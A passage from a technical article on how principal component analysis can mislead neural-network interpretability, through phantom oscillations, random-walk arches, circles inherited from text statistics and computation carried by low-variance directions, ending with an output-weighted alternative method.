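Suppose the inputs form a ring, like the months, and the similarity of two inputs depends only on how far apart they are, so that $G_{ij} = c(i-j)$. Moving every input one place along the ring then leaves $G$ unchanged. If we multiply $G$ by a cosine wave that completes a whole number of cycles around the ring, we get

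$$\sum_j c(i-j)\cos\omega j = \Big(\sum_m c(m)\cos\omega m\Big)\cos\omega i$$

because the sine terms cancel when $c(m)=c(-m)$. The result is the same wave times a number, so the wave is an eigenvector and the number in brackets is its eigenvalue. The sine wave of the same frequency has the same eigenvalue, and plotting the two against each other gives a circle.

The formula also explains why the leading components are usually slow waves. If similarity fades gradually with distance, only a small $\omega$ keeps $\cos\omega m$ close to 1 wherever $c(m)$ is large, so slow waves have the largest eigenvalues.

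In *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, Park (2025) derives the same result for random samples from any physical system whose statistics are the same at every site. As the number of samples grows, the components approach Fourier modes, and the variance of each component approaches the average strength of that frequency in the data. The variances therefore carry information about such a system, but the wave shapes don't. In some systems, the strength of the leading wave marks a phase transition.

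Suppose a neural network layer has twelve units, one per month. Each unit outputs 1 for its own month, 0.5 for the months on either side and 0 for the rest. A later layer reads off the month of the most active unit. Neither layer uses an angle, but the months form a perfect circle in PCs 1 and 2, which explain 49.7% of the variance. In PCs 3 and 4, which explain another 32.1%, the months go around a circle twice.

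If the order has two ends, as with years, the waves have to fit between them. The slowest completes about half a cycle from one end to the other, and the next a full cycle. Plotting one component against another then gives a Lissajous curve. PC2 against PC1 is a parabola, which looks like an arch, because $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$. PC3 against PC1 is an S-shaped curve, because $\cos 3\theta = 4\cos^3\theta - 3\cos\theta$.

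### The random walk

A random walk is the standard example of data with smoothness and no other structure. Each position is the previous one plus a random step:

$$x_t = x_{t-1} + \xi_t$$

In a space with many dimensions, independent random steps are nearly perpendicular to one another, so the walk keeps setting off in new directions. The smallest interesting case has four perpendicular steps of length 1 and therefore five positions:

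| Position | Coordinates | PC1 | PC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.60 | −0.17 |
| 3 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0.00 | −0.54 |
| 4 | (1, 1, 1, 0) | −0.60 | −0.17 |
| 5 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | −0.97 | 0.44 |

PC1 moves steadily from one end to the other, while PC2 falls until the middle and then returns exactly to its starting value. All four steps of the walk are alike, and none of them reverses an earlier one. Someone who saw only this plot might still conclude that one process runs throughout while another peaks halfway and then reverses.

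For a walk with $n$ positions, the scores on component $k$ form a cosine with $k$ half-cycles, and the eigenvalue is

$$\lambda_k = \frac{1}{2-2\cos(\pi k/n)} \approx \frac{n^2}{\pi^2k^2}$$

Since $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \dots = \pi^2/6$, the share of the variance on component $k$ approaches

$$\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}$$

which is 61% for the first component, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, derived these shares and confirmed them with a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. Two components hold 76% of the variance, so an analyst who applied the common 70% cut-off would describe this walk as two-dimensional.

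The result holds under several changes to the walk. The steps can come from any distribution with mean zero and finite variance, provided they vary in many more dimensions than there are steps. Adding momentum, which makes each step resemble the last, gives the same shares of variance if the walk is long enough. But a pull back toward the starting point eventually destroys the curves. When the pull removed 10% of the distance at each step, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein could no longer recognise them after 1,000 steps.

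Researchers had used plots of a network's weights during training to visualise learning. In the middle of training, the path of ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, looked almost identical to a random walk. The main difference was extra variance along PC1, as if the walk had a steady drift. The network went on to classify 71% of validation images correctly, so a resemblance to a random walk is not evidence that a network learned nothing, just as an arch is not evidence of a purposeful process.

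The same caution applies to activations followed from layer to layer, because each transformer layer adds its output to a running vector. *the purposeful drunkard*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows that a random walk looks random in its top two principal components when it has 5 dimensions, but traces a smooth curve when it has 500. Its author reports seeing people interpret such a curve, in plots of activations across layers, as one behaviour that develops with depth and another that peaks in the middle layers. Fernando and Guitchounts plotted paths of this general kind across 64 half-layers of Llama, so comparing those paths with simulated random walks would also be useful.

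### Warnings from genetics and neuroscience

Geneticists met this problem before interpretability researchers did. They had applied PCA to genetic data from people in different places, drawn each component as a map, and interpreted the peaks as places from which populations had expanded. Novembre and Stephens (2008), in *Interpreting principal component analyses of spatial population genetic variation*, showed that such peaks also arise when genetic similarity simply falls with distance. According to *Sines of expansion* (2008), a blog post on their paper, the patterns also appear in greenish warblers, whose populations form a geographical ring. The post adds that the expansions may still have happened, but PCA maps are poor evidence for them.

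In neuroscience, Shinn named the effect in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), which traces it to smoothness in the data over time or space and to shifts, where the same signal occurs slightly earlier in some recordings than in others. Dyer and Kording point out in a commentary on Shinn's paper that both properties are common in recordings of brains and behaviour (*Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, 2023).

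PCA on shifted copies of a signal produces waves even if the signal is irregular. In a 2012 blog post, Konstantin made 1,000 copies of one random vector, shifted each by a random amount, and applied PCA. The leading components were nearly pure sine and cosine waves. Averaged over all the shifts, the covariance between the values at two times depends only on the time between them, so the derivation above applies. The twelve-unit month layer can be seen in the same way, since its units share one response pattern, centred on different months.

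Dyer and Kording also stress that very different data can have identical components. Their examples include a single cloud of points, a mixture of several clouds and a line drawing of a dinosaur. This happens because PCA uses only the similarities in $G$, and many arrangements of points share the similarities that determine the components. Testing the components on held-out data doesn't solve the problem, because the held-out data are just as smooth and produce the same waves.

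### Circles inherited from text

Even a real, stable, learned shape can come from the training data rather than from anything the network computes. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) traces the circle of months, the curve of historical years and the maps of places in language models to how often words occur near each other.

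They begin with word embedding models such as word2vec, which learn only from pairs of nearby words and have no later layers that could do arithmetic. These models approximately factorise a table with entries

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ appear close together and $P_iP_j$ is what chance would give. The entry is 0 for words that meet as often as chance predicts and 1 for words that meet three times as often. The principal components of the embeddings are the leading eigenvectors of this table.

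For months, the entries depend almost entirely on the interval between the two months, so the eigenvectors are waves and the months form a circle. Years have two ends and form an open curve. In both cases the association fades roughly exponentially with the interval, and the variance of a wave with frequency $k$ is then proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+\sigma^2k^2}$$

where $\sigma$ measures how slowly the association fades. For high frequencies this falls as $1/k^2$, as in the random walk. The fast waves with little variance account for the "ripples" that researchers had noticed in three-dimensional plots of number lines and years.

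The predicted curves matched both embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the activations of large language models. The 48 contiguous US states are unevenly spaced, but a table based only on distance still predicted their main components qualitatively. These components varied slowly across the map. Karkada and colleagues also prove that a linear map can recover a year or a location from a moderate number of such waves. A successful linear readout of dates or coordinates is therefore another consequence of the text statistics, and adds little evidence that a model computes with those values.

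The circle is hard to remove from the data. Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence of two months from a Wikipedia table of 25,000 words and computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order. They left out "May" because it is also a common verb. Other words supply the missing information, since "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" appears more often near "August". A few strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. In their model of this effect, the eigenvalues for the season grow with the number of seasonal words, while the deletion affects only the 144 entries for pairs of months.

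Karkada and colleagues accept that language models use such geometry, citing studies of arithmetic and line breaks. Their theory explains why the circle appears, but whether a model uses it has to be tested case by case. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has a calendar circle but adds months in base 10 without using it, even though the circle seems suited to that task.

### The defence of the nuclear helix

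Kitouni and colleagues knew of phantom oscillations when they interpreted the helix in their nuclear networks, and they offered two arguments that their components were meaningful. The first is that keeping only the leading components did not cause a large drop in performance, which they would have expected if those components were meaningless.

This shows that the leading components are relevant to the output, but a wave in them could still be a phantom, because phantom waves can carry plenty of information. In the twelve-unit month layer, keeping only PCs 1 and 2 leaves the right unit most active for all twelve months, even though the network identifies months with separate detectors and the circle is a by-product.

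Intervening on the circle gives a different result. Rotating it by 30 degrees, with the other components unchanged, should make a network that uses the angle answer with the next month. In the month layer, all twelve answers stay the same, because the original month's unit is still the most active, at 0.96 against 0.54 for the next month's unit. The nuclear study included a similar intervention, changing the helix's frequency, which is better evidence than the truncation curve.

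They also argue that the components have a richer structure than noise would produce. Phantom oscillations usually have a different frequency on each component, with the slowest first. The proton embeddings instead showed a periodic pattern and a split between even and odd numbers.

The split and the windings are both good evidence against smoothness as the full explanation. The split makes 50 in some respects more like 52 than like 51, and smooth data have no such pattern in their leading components. On an ordering with two ends, smoothness alone should give PC2 about one full cycle and PC3 one and a half, but a helix that winds several times needs two components with the same, higher frequency. The helix also depends on what the network predicts, which counts against a purely generic effect.

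It is unclear whether these patterns are part of the algorithm or inherited from the data. Nuclear binding energies alternate between even and odd numbers. If similarity depends only on distance, and is higher at even distances than at odd ones, then the eigenvalue formula gives a large eigenvalue to the fastest wave, which flips its sign at every step. The split can therefore follow from symmetry in the data, as the circle of months does. Any smooth representation of a ring would give a single circle, so the circle in modular addition, which Kitouni and colleagues also cite as an example of rich structure, doesn't by itself show an algorithm. The frequencies in modular addition are more informative. In the network with $p=91$, the leading circle had frequency 35, which puts consecutive numbers 138 degrees apart, so smoothness in counting order can't be the cause.

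Selection is also a problem, because Kitouni and colleagues fitted their helix to the "visually most helix-like portion" of the projection. Searching for the best-looking stretch makes any wavy curve look more like a helix, and only a comparison with artificial data put through the same search could show by how much.

### Controls

The most direct control is surrogate data, which are artificial activations that are as smooth as the real ones but have no other structure. For the proton embeddings, we could measure how quickly similarity fades as the difference between two numbers grows. To make a surrogate, we would draw a random curve over the numbers for each coordinate of the embedding, with similarity fading at the same rate. We would make a thousand surrogates, apply PCA to each, and fit a helix to its most helix-like stretch. If a helix fits the real embeddings better than it fits 990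 of the surrogates, smoothness alone is an unlikely explanation.

The surrogates should not match the real activations too closely. If they had exactly the same matrix $G$, they would also have the same scores, so every real pattern would appear in them and the test could never succeed. One or two numbers, such as the rate of fading and the total variance, are enough to describe the smoothness.

For paths across layers or training, a simple surrogate can be made by shuffling the steps and adding them up again. This changes only the order of the steps, so the start, the end and the size of each step stay the same. The walk with four perpendicular steps gives the same arch after every shuffle, so the arch is not evidence of a matching computation.

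Shuffling the positions themselves is less useful. A comment on *the purposeful drunkard* proposes a permutation test that breaks the correlations in the data and compares the variance of each component before and after. A random walk would easily pass because its positions are strongly correlated, so the test detects only smoothness. Shuffling the labels has a similar limit. It changes only which number belongs to which point in the PCA plot, so the numbers on a phantom arch will also be in far better order than shuffled ones. Shuffled labels are much more informative when the analyst has fitted a shape to them by regression, as in the studies of belief states and of the number helix.

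An untrained copy of the network shows what the architecture and inputs produce without training. If the inputs are smooth, as with successive frames of a video, random weights will often preserve the waves. But if each input has its own random embedding, as in the nuclear and modular networks, an untrained network will show no order. The order in the trained network must then come from training, though it may still just reflect the data's statistics.

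We can check for this by applying PCA directly to the data. For text, this means using a table of word counts, as Aitken and colleagues did for their classifiers, or a simple embedding model like those of Karkada and colleagues. If the months form the same circle there, the circle in a language model needs no further explanation. A difference would be more interesting, such as a circle that becomes clearer from layer to layer when the context shows that "May" is a month. For the nuclear networks, we could apply PCA to the table of binding energies, with one row per proton number, after handling the missing entries for nuclei that do not exist.

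Geneticists have also tried building the correction into the method. *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* (Frichot, Schoville and colleagues, 2012) combines PCA with a statistical model of how similarity falls with distance, so that the components describe variation that distance doesn't explain. A version for activations would need a similar model of smoothness along numbers, layers or time. It could also remove a smooth representation that the network actually uses.

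### Turning points with a meaning

A curve that resembles a phantom may still be informative, particularly at its turning points. Another comment on *the purposeful drunkard* argues that if a process develops in stages, PC1 tends to become a "developmental clock" that measures progress instead of elapsed time. PC2 then tends to turn at the midpoint of development, which may be far from the midpoint in training steps. The commenter had seen this in a few systems but had only partly proved it.

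*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) describes a case in which an independent measurement supports the interpretation of the components. Its transformers were trained to infer a linear rule from the examples in a prompt, with the rules drawn from a fixed set of $M$. A network can learn ridge regression, which also works for new rules, or it can learn to consider only those $M$ rules. The researchers applied PCA to the networks' predictions at many points in training. PC1 seemed to follow training progress, and PC2 the difference between the two strategies.

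With few rules, the networks went straight to the strategy specific to that set of rules. With 362 or more, they went straight to ridge regression and stayed there. In between, the paths bent toward ridge regression before turning away. For $M$ from 16 to 128, the error on new rules fell and then rose over the same period, as expected if the networks first approached the general method and then moved away from it. That error does not depend on the PCA. Smoothness would have bent the paths at every $M$, so it can't explain why they bent only at intermediate values.

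## When low-variance directions carry the computation

PCA can also mislead in the opposite way, because a network may compute with directions that have too little variance to appear in a plot of the leading components. The two-circle network whose output depends only on the small circle was designed to do this, but ordinary training can also produce networks that do.

### An easy and a hard feature

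Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small network to give two separate yes-or-no answers about a list of zeros and ones. The easy answer repeats one of the inputs, $A$. The hard answer is the parity of four others, which is 1 if their sum is odd and 0 if it is even:

$$f_{\text{easy}} = A, \qquad f_{\text{hard}} = (W+X+Y+Z) \bmod 2$$

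The remaining inputs are noise. The network learned the easy answer almost at once and the hard one much later, but it eventually got both right on every new input.

They then examined the last hidden layer, whose 64 units feed directly into the two outputs. To find how much of the variance each feature accounts for, they used linear regression to predict the centred activation $h_c$ from the feature's value $f$:

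$$R_f^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb E\,\lVert W_f f - h_c\rVert^2}{\mathbb E\,\lVert h_c\rVert^2}$$

where $W_f$ holds the fitted weights. As Lampinen and colleagues report in their 2025 paper, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%.

A network with these figures can still answer both questions perfectly. A feature with two equally common values splits the activations into two groups, and the variance it explains is a quarter of the squared distance between the groups' means. A feature that explains ten times as much variance therefore has groups about 3.2 times as far apart. The output layer can compensate with weights about 3.2 times as large for the hard feature.

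An intervention confirmed that both features affect the model's answers. Moving activations along the line between one feature's two group means flipped every answer about that feature. The other answers changed only when the move was extremely large. The hard feature needed a smaller move, as we would expect if its groups are closer together.

In the plane of PCs 1 and 2, the activations formed two clusters that corresponded to the easy feature, with almost no trace of the hard one, so someone who saw only this plot could wrongly conclude that the network just copies one input. When the researchers kept only two components, accuracy on the easy feature remained perfect, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four. When they removed the leading components instead, accuracy on the easy feature fell first.

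The hard feature can appear on an early component. It was on PC3 in a network with one easy feature, but each additional easy feature moved it down by one, to PC6 in a network with four. Elman found his clearest evidence about embedded clauses on PC11, and a language model has to represent far more features than any of these networks.

### Where the gap comes from

The easy feature explains more variance partly because the network learns it first. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature first and added the easy one later, the easy feature still explained more variance, but by a smaller margin. In networks trained on both features together, the easy feature's share of the variance kept growing long after the network had learned it, particularly while accuracy on the hard feature was rising fastest.

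The other cause is that a network can represent a nonlinear feature in several ways. Even for the parity of two inputs, one network might compute OR and AND and subtract AND from OR, while another might detect "only $X$" and "only $Y$" and add the two.

| $X$, $Y$ | OR | AND | Only $X$ | Only $Y$ | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
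| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the four input pairs are equally common, PC1 explains two thirds of the variance in either network and PC2 one third. PC1 is the number of inputs that are on in the network with OR and AND, and the difference $X-Y$ in the network with the other pair of units. In both networks, parity lies entirely on PC2, and PC1 is only a by-product of computing parity. OR and AND have the same values for (0, 1) and (1, 0), while the other pair has the same values for (0, 0) and (1, 1), so we can't convert either representation into the other. The two PCA plots would differ even though the networks give identical answers.

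To count such by-products, Lampinen and colleagues repeated the regression with a separate indicator for each of the 16 combinations of the four hard inputs. In the small example, this would raise the hard feature's share from one third to 100%. In the trained networks, it did not close the gap by itself, but it did when combined with training on the hard feature first. In some cases the hard feature then came out slightly ahead.

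The variance a feature explains also depends on how common it is. Features present in 10% of the inputs explained less variance than equally difficult features present in half of them. The researchers point out that rare features have less influence on training, but part of the difference is arithmetic. A feature with probability $p$ contributes $p(1-p)$ times the squared distance between the average activations for inputs with and without it. Since $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when $p = 0.5$ and 0.09 when $p = 0.1$, the rarer feature would explain only 36% as much variance even if the distances were equal. In transformers, features the network had to output earlier also usually explained more variance.

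The bias toward easy features has exceptions. Some image networks represented shape more strongly than colour, although they learned colour first, and the preference reversed when the images contained several objects. In the small networks, combining certain optimizers with dropout, which switches off random units during training, produced a slight bias toward the hard feature. We therefore can't infer a feature's difficulty from its variance. The experiments used small networks and artificial data, though Lampinen and colleagues cite compatible findings by Fel and colleagues in networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

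Concentrating on the low-variance directions instead would not help. Lampinen and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that when a layer feeds two outputs through linear weights, only two dimensions affect the answers, so nearly all of its 64 dimensions are irrelevant. They also warn that interventions do not remove the bias, because researchers usually intervene on directions that PCA or a similar method has already suggested. Their main advice is to describe the network's behaviour as completely as possible. In the small network, checking both answers would reveal that the leading components do not account for one of them.

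### Computing on encrypted numbers

The same 2025 paper uses homomorphic encryption, a way of computing with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, to show how much representation and computation can differ in principle. Each step produces an encrypted result that decrypts to the number the ordinary calculation would have reached at that step.

A simple version works for addition modulo 7. To add 2 and 4, we disguise each number by adding a random key. With keys 5 and 6, the numbers become 0 and 3, which sum to 3. Subtracting both keys then gives $3-11=-8$, which is 6 modulo 7, the right answer. If we choose new keys at random for every sum, a disguised 2 is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 6. A PCA plot of the disguised numbers would therefore show no order, even though the calculation is systematic. This version can only add, while fully homomorphic schemes can carry out any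 combination of additions and multiplications.

Homomorphic encryption shows that a system can follow an exact algorithm without representing its variables in any readable form, so an unstructured plot does not prove that a network has no algorithm. But Lampinen and colleagues note that such encryption is generally too slow for many practical uses, and suggest that similar constraints may push brains and trained networks toward simpler representations. A network that gives readable answers also has to decrypt them somewhere, so the example is less discouraging for someone who can examine the whole network rather than a single layer.

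### A bracket language

Low-variance directions are particularly easy to overlook if the network needs them only for unusual inputs. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested for this with small transformers trained to predict the next token in strings of balanced brackets, such as `([]){}`. Their language has 20 types of bracket, and the training strings nest them at most ten deep. A closing bracket has to match the most recent bracket still open, and the researchers scored whether the model chose the right type when the two brackets were at least ten positions apart.

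They trained on 200,000 strings and tested on three kinds of new ones:

- Seen structures repeat the pattern of opening and closing from a training string with different bracket types, so `([])` might become `{()}`.
- Unseen structures have new patterns.
- Unseen depths nest the brackets more deeply than in training.

The transformer had two layers, one attention head per layer and 32-dimensional activations. Its accuracy was perfect on seen structures, nearly perfect on unseen structures and about 75% on unseen depths.

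Yao and colleagues had earlier written an algorithm for this task by hand, also for a two-layer transformer. The first layer counts an opening bracket as 1 and a closing bracket as −1 and averages over the string so far, which gives the current depth divided by the position. An MLP then assigns each depth its own direction. The second layer attends to the most recent opening bracket at the current depth. In `([]`, for example, the depths are 1, 2 and 1. The most recent opening bracket at depth 1 is the round one, so if the next bracket is a closing one, it must be round.

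Friedman and colleagues looked for this algorithm in the second attention head. A head computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for each token it can attend to, and gives the most weight to the tokens whose keys have the largest dot product with the query. They projected the keys and queries onto their leading singular vectors. In this projection, a vector's direction encoded the depth and its length increased with position. The dot product would then be largest for the latest bracket at the right depth, as in the handwritten algorithm. Another component showed whether the depth was odd or even, which is useful because there is always an even number of tokens between a bracket and its match.

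The plots therefore supported a specific candidate algorithm. To see how much of the network's behaviour the leading directions preserve, the researchers computed the attention scores from the projected vectors:

$$s_{ij} = q_i^\top V_k V_k^\top \kappa_j$$

Here $q_i$ is the query at position $i$, $\kappa_j$ is the key at position $j$, and $V_k$ contains the first $k$ singular vectors, calculated from 1,000 training strings.

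With only four dimensions, the simplified network matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions on seen structures. Agreement was much lower on unseen structures, even though the original still handled them almost perfectly, and it also fell on unseen depths. The strings with seen structures were all short, but length alone doesn't explain the gap, because it also appeared on short strings with unseen structures.

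The simplified head tended to attend to a bracket that was too early by an even number of positions, so the projection seems to have preserved whether a depth was odd or even but blurred the exact depth. Even with eight dimensions, the simplified head did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. Friedman and colleagues suspect that the network uses additional directions for deeper levels, which PCA on shallower strings would miss. Replacing the keys and queries with cluster centres led to similar gaps, so the problem is not specific to PCA.

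### A simplification that does too well

In another test, Friedman and colleagues made the second head attend only to the highest-scoring key. This change requires no fitting to data, and it reproduced the original network's behaviour well on seen and unseen structures. On unseen depths, however, the simplified network was slightly more accurate than the original.

In some of the cases where the original failed, it gave the right bracket the most attention but spread too much over the others. Suppose the right key scores 5 points more than each of $n$ others. The usual attention formula gives it a weight of

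$$\frac{e^5}{e^5+n}$$

which is 94% with 10 other keys but only 43% with 200. Attention to a single key would give it 100% in both cases. "The head attends to the matching bracket" is thus a good description of the mechanism, but anyone who relied on it would overestimate how well the network handles deep nesting.

### Code in unfamiliar languages

Friedman and colleagues also trained four-layer transformers to predict the next character in Java functions. They reduced the keys and queries of one attention head at a time and measured how often the simplified model agreed with the original on characters that the original predicted correctly. Agreement was consistently higher on new Java functions than on functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go. Deeper nesting in Java had no noticeable effect, perhaps because other parts of human-written code help to predict the type of bracket.

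The gap was larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function, and smaller for spaces and Java keywords. In the most extreme case, keeping only 16 of a head's 64 dimensions reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in an unfamiliar language. This head appears to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and helps the model copy what came next. An analyst who saw the 25% error rate in Java would already have known that the projection was poor, but would have underestimated the error in other languages.

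Some shifts in the data cause no gap. In a task that translates instructions such as "turn thrice" into a sequence of commands, the projections worked equally well when the verb "jump" appeared in new combinations. This fits earlier evidence that networks that handle these combinations correctly place "jump" near the other verbs, so the familiar components cover it too. Longer sequences caused a small gap. Friedman and colleagues studied only small models and simplified one part of a model at a time. They expect that simplifying a whole circuit might have larger effects.

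### Why a percentage of variance is a poor guide

In *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis* (2023), Harley, Stinis and colleagues compared how much variance principal components hold with how well they support classification, using a ResNet-18 trained to sort small photographs into ten classes. They scaled the units to equal variance, projected the activations after each block of layers onto the first $d$ components, and trained three simple classifiers on the projections. In the later half of the network, the components needed for 90% of the best accuracy held only 20% to 40% of the variance. After the last three blocks, two or three components were enough to reach that accuracy.

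In the earlier blocks, a support vector machine, which separates classes with flat boundaries, kept improving as the researchers added low-variance components. A cut-off at 90% of the variance could therefore discard useful information in the earlier layers, and it would keep far more components than necessary in the later ones. However, the researchers measured the accuracy of the added classifiers and did not run ResNet-18 itself on the reduced activations. The results show where class information is available, but not which components the network uses.

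In language models, massive activations, the very large values in a few coordinates, can make the percentage even less informative. Delisle and Tan found that PC1 explained between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. If $w_1$ is PC1's share, the unexplained fraction of the total variance is

$$u = w_1 u_1 + (1-w_1)\,u_{\text{rest}}$$

where $u_1$ and $u_{\text{rest}}$ are the unexplained fractions on PC1 and outside it. When $w_1$ is close to 1, $u$ can be tiny even if $u_{\text{rest}}$ is large. Their sparse autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. The same formula applies to truncation, so keeping components that explain 99.96% of the variance could lose just as much. Delisle and Tan recommend measuring the variance outside PC1 separately.

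Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, measured how much variance single coordinates hold. One coordinate held 59% of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B and one held 32% in Llama-3.1-8B, while the largest in OLMo-3 held only 1.4%. The effect is visible in the participation ratio, an estimate of how many dimensions the variance really occupies:

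$$\text{PR} = \frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance on component $i$. For the two-circle layer, it is about 2.9. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation raised the ratio from 1.0 to 39 in Qwen, from 1.5 to 89 in Llama and from 43 to 94 in OLMo-3.

Such outliers also weaken the control that uses random directions with the same covariance as real activations. In Qwen, nearly all these random directions point toward the outlier. The 95th percentile of their overlap with one subspace of interest was 0.92 in Qwen and 0.26 in OLMo-3, where 1 means that a direction lies wholly inside the subspace. A real feature would be hard to distinguish from the Qwen baseline. Reblitz-Richardson recommends rescaling the coordinates and leaving out the tokens that cause the outliers.

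The outliers are not always so large. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the largest coordinate held about 9% of the variance on average, ranging from 1% to 17% across models, and that the top five together held about 19%. The choice of models, layers and tokens probably accounts for much of the difference. A principal component can also combine several outlying coordinates, so its share of the variance may be much larger than any single coordinate's.

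*All Bark and No Bite* (2021) describes an outlying coordinate in the final layer of XLNet that has an average value of 180, while the other coordinates average close to zero. Centring the activations before PCA removes a constant offset like this, but not variation from token to token. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) linked outlying coordinates in BERT and RoBERTa to how often tokens occur in the training data, and *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) argues that such coordinates help models favour frequent tokens. A leading component can therefore be useful to a language model but irrelevant to the task a researcher is trying to explain.

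### Truncating a language model

Salfati (2026) ran a more direct test on a language model in *Variance Is Not Importance*, a study of compression. Salfati projected GPT-2's activations in blocks 3 to 8 onto their leading components and measured perplexity (lower is better), which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model would be choosing among.

| Components kept | Variance explained | Perplexity |
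|---|---|---|
| 8 | About 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | About 99% | 524 |
| 256 | About 99.9% | 145 |
| All 768 | 100% | 47 |

Keeping the last 0.1% of the variance lowers perplexity from 145 to 47. This is strong evidence against choosing components by the percentage of variance they explain, but it doesn't show that any particular low-variance direction contains an algorithm. Predicting ordinary text requires many kinds of information, and errors introduced in one block can grow in the next.

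Salfati also compared the top 128 principal components of a layer in Mistral 7B with the 128 directions that correlate best with the model's final layer, and found an overlap of 4%. Two random 128-dimensional subspaces of Mistral's 4,096 dimensions would overlap by about 3% on the usual measure. This suggests that the leading components align with those directions hardly better than random ones would, rather than systematically avoiding them.

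### Broader data and shifted inputs

If the components miss directions that matter only for unusual inputs, an obvious remedy is to include such inputs when computing them. Friedman and colleagues expect this to help in some cases, and work on larger language models supports them. These models store key and value vectors for earlier tokens, and engineers can save memory by projecting them onto fewer dimensions. In *OjaKV*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) fitted such a projection to Wikipedia text and measured the share of the vectors' squared length that it lost. It lost 3.5% on the original text and 25.5% on news articles, but 9.7% on the articles after they updated it on a short stretch of the news text. This comparison does not measure the model's predictions, so it replicates only part of what Friedman and colleagues found.

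The proportions of the data mixture also affect a direction's variance. Suppose a direction has a variance of 4 on code and none on other text, with the same mean on both. If code makes up 1% of the data, the overall variance is only 0.04, less than that of a direction with a variance of 0.1 on all text. If code makes up half of the data, the variance rises to 2. *KV Cache Transform Coding for Compact Storage in LLM Inference* (2025) uses equal amounts of general web text and mathematical reasoning so that the compressed models would perform well on both kinds of task.

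More data won't help if a direction has low variance even on the inputs where the network uses it, as the parity feature does in the small network. *Attention-Weighted Value Projection for KV-Cache Compression* (2026) gives a two-dimensional example whose numbers fit two tokens with the values $(3,1)$ and $(-3,1)$. A head that attends equally to both tokens outputs the average of their values, $(0,1)$. PCA without centring keeps only the first coordinate, whose squared size is nine times as large, and so loses the entire output. Centring would fix this example, because the second coordinate is constant, but it would not fix the parity feature. The more general remedy is to weight directions by their effect on the output.

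We can test the components on inputs that differ, in a way chosen beforehand, from the data used to compute them. We should compare the simplified network's predictions with the original network's, not just with the right answers, because a simplification that improves accuracy is also unfaithful. The test should include inputs on which the original network fails, since a correct account of the algorithm should predict those failures too.

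The sentiment networks would be a good place to try this. Their two leading components contain the running total of word values but not the short-lived movements that follow words such as "not". Keeping only those two components might therefore reduce accuracy only slightly on typical reviews but much more on reviews with many negations.

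## Choosing directions by their effect on the output

PCA ranked the parity feature low because it measures only how much the activations vary, not how later layers use them. We can also calculate how much the output would change if we moved an activation slightly in a given direction. *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) combines the two measurements in a method called Algorithmic Core Extraction (ACE), which selects directions along which the activations vary and on which the output depends. The idea comes from control theory, where engineers simplify a model of a system by discarding internal states that its inputs can't change or that have no effect on its outputs.

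### From activations and gradients to a core

ACE starts from the matrix of centred activations, $H_c$, with one row for each of $N$ inputs. We then choose a function $f$ that turns an activation into the $K$ numbers we care about, such as the network's scores for the possible answers. Its Jacobian at one input is a $K \times d$ matrix, which holds the derivative of each number with respect to each coordinate of the activation. Stacking the Jacobians of all the inputs gives a matrix $J$ with $NK$ rows. The next step is a singular value decomposition of the product:

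$$H_c J^\top = U\Sigma V^\top$$

Each entry of $H_cJ^\top$ is the dot product of the centred activation for one input, A, with the gradient of one output number at an input B, possibly the same. It estimates how much that number would change if we added A's centred activation to B's activation. Directions that have no variance or don't affect the output contribute nothing to these entries.

The columns of $U$ assign weights to inputs, so we must convert them into directions in activation space. We take the first $r$ columns, $U_r$, and compute $H_c^\top U_r$, which sums the activations using those weights. We then replace these $r$ vectors with perpendicular unit vectors that span the same subspace, and use them as the columns of a matrix $Q$. This subspace is the algorithmic core. We test it by keeping only the core (truncation) or removing it (ablation), with $Q$ in place of $P$.

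To describe what happens inside the core, we compute its coordinates $z = Q^\top(h-\mu)$ and use least squares to find a matrix $A$, the operator, that predicts each step from the one before:

$$z_{t+1} \approx A z_t$$

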